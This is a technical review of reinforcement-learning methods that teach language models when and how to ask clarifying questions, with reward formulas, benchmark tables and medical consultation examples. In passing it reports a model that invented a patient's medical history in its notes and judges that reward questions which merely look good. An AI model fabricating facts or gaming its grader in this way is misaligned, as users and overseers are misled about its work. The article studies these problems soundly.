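- The share of questions that the shortened report doesn't already answer.
- The share that aren't near-copies of each other or of questions about other reports.
- The share that are answerable.
- The average importance of the categories they ask about, with weights from 0.340 for error information down to 0.065 for external references.

If a set of questions fails an early test, it gets nothing for the later ones. Suppose the policy asks three different questions, about the error message, the software version and the steps that reproduce the bug, and the user can answer two of them. The scores are 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.22, so the reward is 0.72. If the policy asked only for the error message and the user could supply it, the reward would be 0.84. Because the formula averages over questions instead of summing over them, a policy gains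 nothing by making its list longer.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, on this reward and tested it on 250 reports. GPT-5 played the user.

| Who asks the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| CLARITI before reinforcement learning | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| CLARITI, trained without the answerability score | 24.4% | 2.5 |
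| CLARITI, trained without the importance score | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but with the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI reached 88 percent of the success rate achieved with full reports and asked 41 percent fewer questions than GPT-5. The agent already reached 54 percent of that rate without asking anything, so CLARITI closed about three quarters of the gap. Its three-task lead over GPT-5 is well within chance, so the reduction in questions is the clearer result.

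It is less clear why the reward works. The model's questions hardly helped before reinforcement learning, even though 38.2 percent of them were answerable, slightly more than the 37.3 percent afterwards. The share of answerable questions evidently doesn't predict success by itself. The number of questions and their subjects also matter. After training, 26.4 percent of CLARITI's questions were about errors, compared with 10.2 percent of GPT-5's.

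### Asking compared with carrying on

Vijayvargiya and colleagues didn't use task success as the reward because they would have had to run the coding agent, for up to 30 steps, after every set of questions. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, accept this kind of cost for shorter tasks. They run the conversation several times from the same point, with the same hidden goal, and compare two averages:

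value of a question = average result after asking it − average result after carrying on without it

When the policy continues, it may still ask questions on its own, so a question gets no credit for information the policy would have obtained anyway. A small separate model learns to predict each question's value and chooses which questions to try next. The researchers keep remeasuring these values because, as the policy learns, it may get better at using answers or at managing without them.

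This definition separates information from usefulness. If an agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline, learning the user's favourite airline reveals something about the user but doesn't help with the choice, whereas an arrival deadline might decide between them. The paper also gives a mathematical example, in which a user has tossed a coin and picked a number from 1 to 1,000, and the agent only has to say which side the coin landed on. The number contains about ten times as much information as the coin toss, but learning it leaves the agent's chance of success at one half.

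The objection applies to Deng and colleagues' reward, because the user's goal can include details that don't affect the task. It applies less to CIGAsk, which measures only the probability of the right answer. When CLEAT chose its training questions by information gain instead of predicted value, its average scores were lower in all six settings tested. With Qwen3-4B, the full method had the highest average in all ten main settings, but some of the leads were small. On AskMind it scored 48.4 percent, compared with 46.3 for the best alternative, and repeated runs varied by more than that difference.

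### A judge without an answer key

*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) uses the least information of all. A reply gets up to 1 point for putting its reasoning and its question in the right format, and 1 more if a judge model rates the question as good. The judge rates relevance, clarity and specific focus, but isn't given what the user wants. On simulated requests to book hotels, trains and restaurants, the success rate rose from 25.6 to 46.2 percent, and conversations became shorter. But a version trained on pairs of conversations, with and without the necessary question, reached 45.7 percent, so the judge's score may add little.

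The reward has no penalty for unnecessary questions, as the researchers acknowledge, and the judge gives 0 to any reply without a question. This isn't a problem in their training data, because every conversation there needs a question. The training and test conversations also come from the same collection. When Deng and colleagues replaced their own reward with a judge of question quality, the model did equally well on the shop tasks it had trained on (18.3 percent) but worse on the unfamiliar airline tasks (8.0 percent, compared with 17.3 percent under their own reward). There were only 50 airline tasks, but the result fits the suspicion that a judge rewards questions that look good.

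### When nobody has recorded what is missing

| Method | What earns credit | What the developer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| AskBench | Asking about missing details | The missing details and the right answer |
| DialogGRPO | New details in the user's reply | The complete request, divided into goals and details |
| CIGAsk | A higher probability of the right answer | The right answer, the true intent and whether the request is ambiguous |
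| CLARITI | Answerable questions in important categories | The full report and the importance of each category |
| CLEAT | A better result than carrying on | The user's goal, a test of success and a way to replay the conversation |
| SpeakRL | A question that a judge rates as good | Only that the conversation calls for a question |

CIGAsk's formula doesn't use the true intent, but its simulated user needs that intent to reply. When a real tenant types "Write an email telling my landlord I am moving out", the developer has none of the information in the right-hand column, except perhaps a belief that the policy should ask.

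Zhang and colleagues examined 5,000 queries to a commercial assistant and found that more than half lacked critical information. The models they tested asked for it in fewer than 11 percent of those cases. Yet their training data comes from queries that were originally complete. They kept 4,930 of more than 100,000 queries, rejecting some because they had too few details to remove. The landlord request would probably have been rejected for that reason.

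Requests shortened by a model may also differ from those that people leave incomplete. In AskMind, the missing details are mostly quantities, constraints, time periods and medical context, whereas a third of Wen and colleagues' incomplete questions lacked a preference about the answer. A model can remove only what somebody wrote down, so the rubric won't include a preference that the user has never put into words.

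One way to address this is to estimate what information is missing. *CLAIM (2026)* has a model generate several clarifying questions about different aspects of a request, without a fixed list of categories, and picks the one expected to reduce uncertainty most. Li and colleagues suggest replacing their ambiguity labels with a measure of how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. Both methods depend on the model being uncertain about the information that is missing. If every sampled letter gives thirty days' notice, the model appears certain about the notice period, although the lease may require sixty.

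Another option is to measure whether the reply to a question changes what the policy does next. InfoPO, the method of Kong and colleagues, bases part of its reward on this measure, which requires neither the right answer nor a list of missing details. Because the change may not be an improvement, InfoPO combines this part with a reward for the final result.

A developer could also recover some of the missing information from later messages in ordinary conversations, as Wen and colleagues did. For example, a tenant might write back, "No, I'm leaving on 31 August." But if the tenant corrects the date before sending the letter without telling the assistant, the conversation won't include the correction.

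## Can a rubric grade a whole conversation?

A rubric can grade a whole conversation, and the landlord rubric would need no new item to do so. If the judge waits until the tenant has supplied the date and the notice period, then grades the finished letter, the letter earns 18 of 20 points. The letter with the invented date earned the same 18 but lost points for inventing facts, so under HealthBench's rule the new letter scores 0.90 instead of 0.70. If the policy had also asked for the forwarding address, it could score 1.00. The date item now counts in favour of asking the question, though it counted against it when the judge saw only one reply.

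Developers have taken this idea furthest in medicine, where doctors ask about symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and habits before giving advice. Medical schools already test students on this history-taking with actors who play patients.

### A list of required questions

One way to grade history-taking is to list the questions a competent doctor would ask. *MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 5,200 invented patients. Its rubrics contain more than 60,000 criteria in six categories, or about a dozen criteria per patient.

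| Category | Example of a question |
|---|---|
| Symptoms | Did the pain start suddenly or gradually? |
| Urgency | Do you have chest pain, sweating or shortness of breath? |
| Competing diagnoses | Does the room spin, or do you feel light-headed when you stand up? |
| Medical history | Which medicines do you take, and have you recently started or stopped any? |
| Lifestyle and exposure | Have you travelled recently? |
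| Effect on daily life | Have you needed time off work? |

A language model drafts the criteria from medical guidelines, a second scores the drafts, and a third revises the weak ones. Three experts then vote on each criterion, which stays if at least two approve it. After the conversation, judge models check whether it meets each criterion, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met.

Gong and colleagues had four models from 2025 question simulated patients. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, covering about 52 percent of the required questions after nine or ten turns. DeepSeek-R1 levelled off near 40 percent, and Qwen3-235B rarely exceeded 35 percent, however long the conversation. The prompt told all four to take a history and described what the test would measure, so a tendency not to ask questions can't explain the low scores. The models apparently either failed to identify which questions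 mattered or failed to track which ones they had left to ask.

Gong and colleagues use these rubrics only for testing. As a training reward, a list of required questions would have some of the faults of a single-turn rubric. It gives credit for asking a question even if the answer doesn't help, and the scoring formula deducts nothing for questions that aren't on the list, so a policy could learn to ask every patient the same long series of questions.

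### Grading a consultation from start to finish

*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, August 2026), a Google project, grades the policy's questions together with what it does with the answers. The policy is Gemini 3.5 Flash, playing a doctor who talks to patients by text in consultations of up to 60 turns. It also has to submit a diagnosis, a ranked list of alternatives, an urgency rating, a treatment plan and clinical notes.

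Another copy of Gemini 3.5 Flash plays the patient. It has the full medical record, a personality, and rules about what to reveal. It volunteers its main complaint but gives background facts only when asked directly. If the policy asks several questions at once, the patient answers only the first.

In one case, a 33-year-old woman called Wendi has swollen lips. Two weeks earlier she started taking lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that can cause this. If the doctor asks about her medicines, she says only that she takes a blood pressure pill, and names it only if asked which one. In the published conversation, the policy did ask and made the right diagnosis.

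The training set has 49,870 ordinary cases, 5,000 cases like Wendi's that depend on a withheld fact, and 2,583 adversarial cases. In an adversarial case, the patient might play down the signs of a heart attack, refuse to go to hospital, or keep up a deception over several turns.

When the consultation ends, Gemini 3.1 Pro grades the transcript and the documents:

reward = clinical score − penalties

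The clinical score runs from 0 to 3 and combines 26 items across six dimensions. The judge marks nearly all of the items from 1 to 5.

| Dimension | What the judge assesses | Most it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Urgency, tests, treatment, follow-up and safety | 1.00 |
| Diagnosis | Whether the diagnosis is right and the alternatives are sensible | 0.67 |
| Intake | Questions about symptoms, medicines and past illnesses, lifestyle, and exposures such as travel | 0.33 |
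| Communication | Rapport, gathering information, and response to emotions | 0.33 |
| Documentation | Accurate and well-organised notes | 0.33 |
| Style | Natural questions, no repetition, and a proper ending | 0.33 |

Only the intake dimension and one communication item directly reward gathering information. If the policy never asked Wendi about her medicines, its mark for that intake item might drop from 5 to 1, which would lower the score by 0.08 points. But it would probably miss the diagnosis too, and the same drop there would lower the score by 0.67 points, eight times as much, even before the judge marked down the treatment plan. Most of the credit for a good question therefore comes from the better diagnosis and plan that follow.

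The penalties discourage the policy from guessing. It loses 2 points out of a possible 3 for inventing part of a patient's history, compared with 4 out of 20 in the landlord rubric. It loses 3 points for recommending something harmful. In adversarial cases, it also loses 2 points for not asking a question that the case marks as critical, and 3 for missing a warning sign or rating the case as less urgent than it is. The total penalty can't exceed 3, but one missed warning sign cancels a perfect clinical score.

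The reward also includes a penalty for long conversations, which is 0.1 at 30 turns and rises steadily to 1.0 at 40. Liévin and colleagues added it because the policy otherwise asked about every symptom it could generate. Before turn 30, a question barely lowers the reward unless it repeats an earlier one.

### What the training changed

During training, the median consultation grew from about 18 to 23 turns. Intake, the policy's weakest dimension at the start, improved fastest. The table shows results on 200 new adversarial cases.

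| Outcome | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good diagnosis (4 or 5 out of 5) | 81.0% | 88.0% |
| Missed a warning sign | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Failed to ask a critical question | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| Took a harmful action | 21.5% | 16.5% |
| Rated the case as less urgent than it was | 4.0% | 4.5% |

Missed warning signs fell by 31 percent in relative terms, though the trained policy still missed a warning sign in almost a third of these cases. On ordinary cases, the share of good diagnoses rose only from 86.4 to 88.4 percent. All these figures come from the same kind of case and the same judge as in training, so they mainly confirm that the policy learned to do what was rewarded.

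Doctors' opinions are more independent evidence. Clinicians designed new cases, and board-certified physicians compared the two models' consultations on 97 of them without knowing which model was which. They preferred the trained model overall in 87.6 percent of cases. Its advantage was largest for completeness of information gathering (90.7 percent) and smaller for the treatment plan (75.3 percent) and the diagnosis (66.0 percent). However, a patient who has to type all the answers may care less about thoroughness than a doctor does.

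In one case, the untrained model made up details, like the invented date in the landlord letter. A man of 64 had twice lost the ability to speak clearly that morning, which can be a sign of an imminent stroke. The untrained model asked one compound question about his symptoms and ended the conversation. Its notes then listed high blood pressure, diabetes and drugs for both, although it had never asked about any of them. The trained model asked about his medical history, medicines and family over about ten turns, then sent him to the emergency department. A reviewing physician preferred the trained model's history but wondered whether a doctor should stop to take one in an emergency.

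It is less clear how much the better questions improved diagnosis. CRAFT-MD, an outside test, presents the same cases either as a full description or through a simulated patient whom the model has to question. When the models had to name the disease in their own words, training raised accuracy from 81.3 to 84.5 percent with the full description and from 58.1 to 62.8 percent with questioning. The gap shrank only from 23.2 to 21.7 points, so most of the gain also appeared when the model didn't need to ask anything. Liévin and colleagues report that none of the gains on CRAFT-MD was statistically significant. The gains on AgentClinic, another outside test, were not significant either. Accuracy there rose from 81.4 to 85.6 percent on one set of cases and from 53.5 to 60.0 percent on another.

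They also tested whether showing the untrained model good examples would work as well as training. With five of the best training consultations in its prompt, the model held longer conversations than the trained policy (22.3 turns against 19.9), but its questions covered less of what mattered, and it scored 0.52 out of 1 on intake compared with 0.62.

### Grading a fragment or a stage

Two earlier systems from the Chinese company Baichuan grade smaller pieces of a consultation. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) pairs a patient simulator, based on anonymised medical records, with a model that writes rubrics during training. To train the rubric writer, doctors picked criteria for sample cases and gave each a weight from −10 to +10. The rubric writer's criteria matched the doctors' in 92.7 percent of comparisons, but this measure is lenient because two criteria matched if they covered the same general dimension.

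According to Liévin and colleagues, the multi-turn part of this training scores a slice of the dialogue against criteria written for that slice. In the landlord example, a slice might end with "What date are you leaving?", and a criterion might reward asking it. The developer gets a reward quickly, without simulating the rest of the conversation. But, like a list of required questions, such a criterion rewards the question whether or not the answer helps.

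*Baichuan-M3* (2026) divides the consultation into four stages: taking the history, listing possible diagnoses, ordering tests and making the final diagnosis. Each stage has its own reward, and the consultation moves on only if the work so far is good enough. This solves part of the credit problem, since a wrong final diagnosis needn't count against good early questions. On ScanBench, a test by the same developers, the model scored 74.9 for its questions, higher than GPT-5.2 and human experts. The developers' next model, *Baichuan-M4* (2026), is meant for continuing care and also gets rewards for individual spans.

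Stages suit medicine because consultations follow a familiar order. They would be harder to define for a letter or a travel plan, where the need for a question may appear only halfway through the work. Even in medicine, a doctor may have to ask the patient a new question after seeing a test result. Liévin and colleagues argue that both Baichuan systems give up training on the complete encounter to make the problem manageable. No published experiment seems to have compared fragments, stages and whole conversations using the same model and cases.

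### Does practice at asking cost points on single replies?

If rubrics for single replies penalize questions, we might expect a model trained to ask them to score lower. Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide a test of this in *Doctor-R1*, where they trained Qwen3-8B on consultations with simulated patients and then measured it on HealthBench, which grades only the last reply.

Their reward has two parts. After every turn, a judge scores the policy on eight qualities, including information gathering, completeness, accuracy and empathy. A dangerous reply gets −1 regardless of its other qualities. At the end of the conversation, the policy gets 1 for the right diagnosis, 0.5 for a partly right one and 0 for a wrong one. The policy can also look up its own most successful past exchanges while it works.

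| Version of the model | HealthBench overall | Context seeking | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.1 | 16.4 | 27.2 |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 29.5 | 22.8 | 33.5 |
| Trained without the per-turn reward | 32.6 | 25.2 | 38.8 |
| Full method | 36.3 | 26.4 | 40.9 |

The full method improved on the original model in all seven of HealthBench's conversation themes and on all five qualities. Completeness, which a reply containing only a question would fail, rose more than context seeking did. The AskBench model that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned on dialogues lost more than half its HealthBench score, but the fine-tuning result here suggests such a drop is avoidable.

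The per-turn reward explains some of the gain, because the eight qualities it rewards overlap with those that HealthBench grades. The score still rose by 7.5 points without that reward, so the overlap can't explain the whole gain. A policy that has to reach a diagnosis also learns to stop asking questions and give an answer.

The results don't show that the model asked many more questions. Lai and colleagues don't report how often its HealthBench replies contained a question. On MAQuE, a test with simulated patients, the model's coverage of relevant information rose only from 33.5 to 38.5 percent. Its empathy score rose from 43.2 to 93.8, which suggests that much of what it learned was how to respond with more empathy.

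Comparisons with other models in the same study are less reliable. For example, the study reports an overall HealthBench score of 33.2 for Baichuan-M2, which is higher than that model's score on any of the seven themes, although an average can't be higher than every score that goes into it.

### Turning a rubric into questions

Outside medicine, the case for asking first is strong when the work takes a long time. A deep research agent may search and read for half an hour before it delivers a report, so a misunderstanding wastes much more time than it would in a chat. In *IntentRL*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to question the user before such an agent starts.

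They get the questions from rubrics for finished reports. They began with 50 research tasks from DeepResearch Bench, a collection in which each task comes with a grading rubric, and built the training data as follows:

1. A language model makes the request vaguer and keeps a list of the details it removed.
2. It looks through the rubric for requirements that searching can't settle because they depend on what the user wants, such as a focus on market structure.
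3. It turns both lists into multiple-choice questions and links those that make sense only after an earlier answer.
4. A program follows different routes through the questions, which yields 371 conversations with 2,347 turns.

This procedure would turn the landlord rubric's item "gives the move-out date" into the question "What date are you leaving?" The items that make a single-turn rubric unfairly penalize clarifying questions therefore also show which questions the policy should ask.

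The reward applies to one question at a time. A question earns up to 2 points for how closely its meaning matches a detail worth asking about at that moment, plus 1 point if it is a single question or half a point if it combines two. In a second round of training with a simulated user, the policy also loses points for repeating itself or going off topic. After nine questions, another model summarises the answers as a new request for the research agent.

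Luo and colleagues tested this on the other 50 tasks with four commercial research agents. The table gives the reports' overall scores. The middle column shows the best result among the agents' own clarification features and three other trained or prompted questioners, including CollabLLM.

| Research agent | No questions | Best alternative | IntentRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 39.4 | 41.9 | 43.7 |
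| Gemini | 39.4 | 43.7 | 45.3 |
| OpenAI | 36.6 | 41.5 | 44.9 |
| Tavily | 39.4 | 41.1 | 42.1 |

Every agent's reports improved, mainly in depth, coverage and adherence to the request, and hardly at all in readability. But the test favours asking questions, because the researchers made the requests vague on purpose and took some of the simulated user's preferences from the rubric that later graded the report. A good question could therefore reveal part of the rubric.

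Another test avoids the first problem and probably the second. It pairs unaltered research tasks with profiles of real people and grades how well each report suits the person. Scores rose by 8 to 15 percent compared with asking no questions, for instance from 5.73 to 6.17 with the Qwen agent. IntentRL scored highest with all four agents, but never by more than about 0.2 points.

The number of questions is fixed in advance, so the policy never decides whether another one is worthwhile. Increasing the number from three to nine raised the share of hidden preferences it uncovered from 14 to 27 percent, and the reports got better, but with twelve questions they got worse. Nine questions may be reasonable before half an hour of research, but that is too many before a short email.

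### What it costs

The most obvious drawback is the amount of computation required. For ResidencyRL, the policy and the simulated patient must write a whole consultation, one message after another, before eight separate judge calls can grade it. GRPO also needs several consultations for each case.

Developers reduce expenses where they can. *Baichuan-M2* reports that large models made more convincing patients but were too expensive to use in training, while small ones gave away facts unprompted or contradicted their own records. The developers therefore split the patient into three parts: one decides when to stop, one writes the reply, and one checks it against the record. *Baichuan-M3* also checks medical claims against outside sources, and it reuses earlier verdicts for similar claims. Reusing verdicts cut searches by about 85 percent, but the system can mistake two claims for the same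 one when only the dose differs.

Grading a whole conversation also delays the reward until the end. ResidencyRL produces one number for a consultation of 20 or more turns, so the question that revealed Wendi's lisinopril gets the same advantage as the one about recent dental work. The policy evidently learned anyway, with more than 57,000 cases and a capable model to start from. A developer with fewer cases or a weaker model might prefer to reward each turn or stage, but would then have to decide in advance what makes a turn good.

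The hardest drawback to avoid is that someone has to write the cases, deciding what the patient is hiding, which question brings it out and what the right answer is. This is comparatively easy in medicine, because reference works record which facts distinguish one disease from another. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the ResidencyRL cases using a database that links symptoms to diagnoses, and a separate model call rejected or corrected incoherent ones. No such database exists for what people want from a letter or a holiday. IntentRL starts from existing rubrics instead, so it can teach only questions about things that a rubric writer thought of.

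Errors in the cases can also go unnoticed. In ResidencyRL, Gemini models wrote the cases, played the patients and graded the results, and the policy was also a Gemini model. If they all make the same error about which facts matter, the policy can earn full marks without asking about the right ones.

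## Do simulated users teach models to ask too much?

Simulated users can teach a model to ask too many questions, because they usually know every answer and never lose patience. The models that Zhao and colleagues trained for AskBench ask more than they need to, but the requests they were trained on may explain this better than the simulated user does. In an October 2026 study, however, models that practised with a patient simulated user asked too few questions once they could decide when to stop.

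### A user who answers everything

By the earlier formula, a question is worth asking if a(1 − p)(H − L) > c. If a simulator has access to the hidden intent and always replies, the answerability a is 1. If the reward also leaves out the user's effort, c is 0, and asking raises the expected reward whenever the guess could be wrong.

The table uses the earlier values for a right and a wrong detail (0.9 and 0.4). It compares such a simulator with a real user who answers 60 percent of the time and for whom each question lowers the value by 0.1.

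| Chance that the guess is right | Guess | Ask the simulated user | Ask the real user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

Asking is the better choice in every row with the simulated user, but only in the first row with the real user. A policy trained on the simulator would interrupt people to check guesses that are 95 percent likely to be right.

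The error is smaller if the reward includes the correct penalty of 0.1 for asking. The policy then learns to ask when its guess has less than an 80 percent chance of being right, while the best threshold for this user is about 67 percent. Between these two thresholds, each needless question loses only a few hundredths of a point.

A simulator can also teach a policy to ask too little. If it provides unprompted details that a real user would leave out, the policy has less reason to ask.

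### Over-asking in AskBench

The table shows how often Zhao and colleagues' two AskBench models asked a question when they should have, and how often they asked one unnecessarily. A redundant question is one the model asks after it has dealt with every item on the rubric.

| Measure | Original model | Trained on missing details | Trained on false premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear tasks answered directly (IN3) | 100% | 62.5% | 50.0% |
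| Vague tasks on which it asked (IN3) | 64.7% | 94.1% | 100% |
| Redundant questions, missing details | 0.3% | 3.0% | 14.1% |
| Redundant questions, underspecified mathematics | 0.5% | 9.7% | 35.4% |
| Redundant questions, false premises | 0.8% | 21.0% | 46.3% |

IN3 has only about eight clear tasks, so five direct answers among them are compatible with a true direct-answer rate from about 25 to 90 percent. The redundant questions are better evidence because the tests for missing details and false premises have 400 conversations each.

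One of the paper's illustrations suggests how such questions arise. A user wrongly believes that the diabetes drug metformin works by making the body release insulin, and asks why it rarely causes low blood sugar. The assistant corrects the mistake, then asks whether the user really meant metformin, even though the user had named the drug three times and the assistant could have answered straight away.

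The training requests may be enough to explain the needless first questions. Zhao and colleagues drew the requests for reinforcement learning from the shortened versions, so every request lacked some information. The AskBench reward also deducts more for an early answer than for a pointless question. Training therefore includes no requests that are best answered immediately, and the policy is never rewarded for recognising one. Their data pipeline can also produce direct answers to complete questions, but their description of the reinforcement learning doesn't mention using them.

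Adding complete requests should help, but perhaps less than a developer would hope. Suppose that on a complete request, a correct first reply earns 1.0 and a question still loses 0.8. Suppose also that the conversation lasts two turns and the final answer is always right. The totals are then:

| First reply | Request is incomplete | Request is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8 | −0.8 + 1.0 = 0.2 |
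| Answer | −2.0 | 1.0 |

If the policy thinks that a request has probability q of being incomplete, asking earns more on average when

1.8q + 0.2(1 − q) > −2.0q + 1.0(1 − q)

which works out at q > 0.17. The policy should therefore still ask about a request that is 80 percent likely to be complete. Raising the penalty for a question about a complete request from 0.8 to 2.0 would move the limit to 0.34. The mixture teaches the policy to tell the two kinds of request apart, but the size of the penalties determines what it does when it isn't sure.

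None of this rules out an effect of the simulated user. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to retrain with the same simulator and include complete requests. Zhao and colleagues replaced the simulator with two other models on 50 conversations and found similar replies. But all three simulators were language models, so the check can't show how people would have replied.

### How simulated users differ from people

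The largest direct comparison so far uses τ-bench, which tests a customer service agent on requests about flights or shop orders. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulators, most of which made the tasks easier.

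The conversations suggest why. People used three words or fewer in 29 percent of their turns, compared with 1 percent for GPT-4o in the same role. In one task, a person returning an air purifier typed a name and postcode, got an error, tried again with a username, and later replied "I am not sure" when the agent asked which order it was. The exchange took eight turns, while GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences and finished in three. A policy trained with GPT-4o as the customer would learn from conversations that understate how much effort its questions require from people.

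Simulators also gave more information at the start. In a smaller test, GPT-5-mini put 43 percent of its words into its first two messages, compared with 32 percent for people. This makes asking look less necessary, so the same simulator can teach a model to ask too little as well as too much. Zhou and colleagues used the simulators only for testing, not for training agents, so their results don't show which effect is stronger.

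A score from 0 to 100 summarises the differences by combining six measures of behaviour, task success and ratings. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. The ratings are a particular concern if a developer wants a simulated user to report how annoying a question was. After each conversation, participants completed a survey on the agent's quality, including whether it had asked too many clarifying questions and how much effort the answers took. GPT-5.1 completed the same survey and rated the experience more favourably than people did. For example, its rating for willingness to use the agent again was 0.83 points higher.

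In *SimulatorArena*, an earlier and more encouraging study, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine different models on mathematics problems or documents. They had GPT-4o play the users and compared the resulting ratings of the models with people's ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that both ranked the models in the same order. A basic simulator reached 0.61 for mathematics and 0.55 for documents. Adding a profile of each user's knowledge, preferences and writing habits raised these figures to 0.77 and 0.70.

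The researchers extracted each profile from that person's real conversation, so the result shows how well a model can imitate someone whose habits are already on record. A developer training on new requests wouldn't have this information. A high correlation also doesn't rule out over-asking. A simulator that slightly overstates the usefulness of every question can still rank nine assistants correctly while teaching a policy to ask too many questions.

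### More realistic simulators

It is hard to fix the simulator by instructing it to be more difficult. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration, it became less polite and held back more information at the start, as intended. But it expressed uncertainty in 13 percent of its turns, up from 7 percent, while people did so in 6 percent. Its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

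Training a simulator on real messages seems to work better. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained the same small assistant with different simulators and kept the judges, scoring criteria and algorithm fixed. One simulator was a 14-billion-parameter model instructed to act as a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on messages people had written to chatbots. The researchers then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants side by side, choosing the better reply at each turn.

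| Assistant trained with | Score with the role-playing user | Score with the fine-tuned user | How often people preferred it to the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulator | 68.5 | 60.9 | |
| Role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score by 20 points in conversations with that simulator, but people liked it no better than the untrained assistant. This is a reason to somewhat discount the published gains from asking clarifying questions, since most come from tests with simulated users. CollabLLM is a counterexample, because its simulated user was also a role-playing model and people did prefer the trained assistant. The two studies used different models and rewards, and either could explain the difference. Suh and colleagues measured preference, not the number of questions,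 so their experiment doesn't show whether the role-playing user caused over-asking.

Training with a larger user simulator produced a significantly better assistant when the simulator was fine-tuned, but not when it was a role-playing chat model. On WildBench, a test built from real requests, the assistant beat its untrained version 67.9 percent of the time after training with a fine-tuned simulator of 7 billion parameters, and 75.0 percent with one of 32 billion. More capable chat models evidently don't simulate users more realistically by default.

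Two projects from 2026 go beyond copying what people wrote. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (May 2026), Sun, Zhou and colleagues argue that a simulator can't learn from a single number why its behaviour was unconvincing. In their method, a judge also writes a critique of each attempt. The simulator tries again using the critique, and reinforcement learning trains it on both attempts. The resulting model, Ditto, scored 0.930 and 0.713 on two tests of user simulation, compared with 0.575 and 0.536 for GPT-5.4. Reinforcement learning without critiques reached 0.863 and 0.683, so the critiques account for the smaller part of the improvement.

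They also found that in simulated social situations, where each character has private goals, ordinary training made the simulator worse at keeping secrets, while training with critiques largely avoided this. This matters for clarifying questions because a simulated user that inadvertently reveals its hidden intent makes even a vague question look useful.

The second project, from October 2026, deals with uncooperative answers directly. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, a project at Meta, trained a simulator in three steps:

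1. It learned to predict the next message that a person wrote in real conversations with assistants.
2. It learned to write a private thought before each message, from a collection in which people had explained why they sent each message and how they felt about the replies.
3. It practised 13 awkward habits in customer support scenarios, such as changing the requirements halfway or failing to cooperate with clarifying questions. The reward depended on whether the habit appeared, at a suitable moment, in a natural way that fitted the task.

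In these scenarios, the simulator can withhold only facts that the user knows. MIMESIS therefore probably learns less about users who can't answer, such as a tenant who has lost the lease, than about users who choose not to.

On RealUserSim, which tests how closely whole conversations resemble those of real users, MIMESIS scored 94.0 and the best general model, Claude Opus 5, scored 80.6. On a broader index of simulation skills, MIMESIS led by less than one point (65.7 against 64.9). Phan and colleagues also report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeds in 82 to 84 percent of τ-bench tasks when leading chat models play the user, compared with 63.6 percent when people do. Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6 percent with GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues took their figure from that data, part of the gap reflects a better agent rather than an easier user.

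More importantly, agents trained with MIMESIS as the simulated user scored 29.5 on average across eight environments, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 in that role. Turning the simulator's private thoughts into coaching notes for the agent raised the average to 31.1. The gains held with each of nine users not used in training, though all nine were simulated. These scores combine many skills, so they aren't evidence that the agents asked fewer needless questions.

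### When people stop answering

Pranav M R and colleagues built impatience into the simulated user itself. In one version, the user answered every question. In the other, it could stop at any point, and the program drew its patience at random:

chance of stopping after at most b questions = (b ÷ B)^1.5

B is the largest number of questions the policy may ask. When B is six, the user has a 35 percent chance of stopping by the third question. On average, the impatient user answers about two thirds of the questions.

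Training with the impatient user brought no advantage, even when the model was tested with other impatient users. It recovered 65.9 percent of the missing details, while the model trained with the patient user recovered 69.1 percent. When the models could choose how much to ask, both asked too little and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than with a fixed allowance of one question per missing detail. This may be because both had to keep asking during training for as long as the rules and the user allowed, so neither practised deciding when to stop. AskBench penalised early answers and produced a model that asks too much, so training with a patient simulator doesn't always lead to the same error.

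The researchers then tested the patient-trained model on people in a preregistered study. Each of the 76 participants completed three rounds with the trained model and three with the original. In each round, the participant looked at a photograph and wrote a prompt for an image generator to recreate it. The assistant asked up to 15 questions, one at a time, and the participant could end the questioning at any point. A bonus for good results discouraged people from skipping the questions to save time.

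| Average per round | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time in seconds | 534 | 440 |
| Gain in similarity between description and target | 0.018 | 0.035 |

People answered a median of three questions per round across all 456 rounds, far below the limit of 15. With the trained model, they answered fewer questions, finished sooner and got a closer match. However, each question was about 21 words longer, so they had more to read and write. The trained model's advantage was clearest when people answered three to five questions. There was no significant difference when they answered one or none.

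This is evidence that people welcome a few good questions before a task like this. It is less clear whether they stopped because they ran out of patience or because they felt they had already described everything important. The researchers favour the second explanation and suggest that future simulators should model patience as running out faster when little of value remains to be said. Answering was also unusually easy in this task because participants could look at the photograph to answer almost any question. A tenant who has to search for a lease to answer a question might stop sooner.

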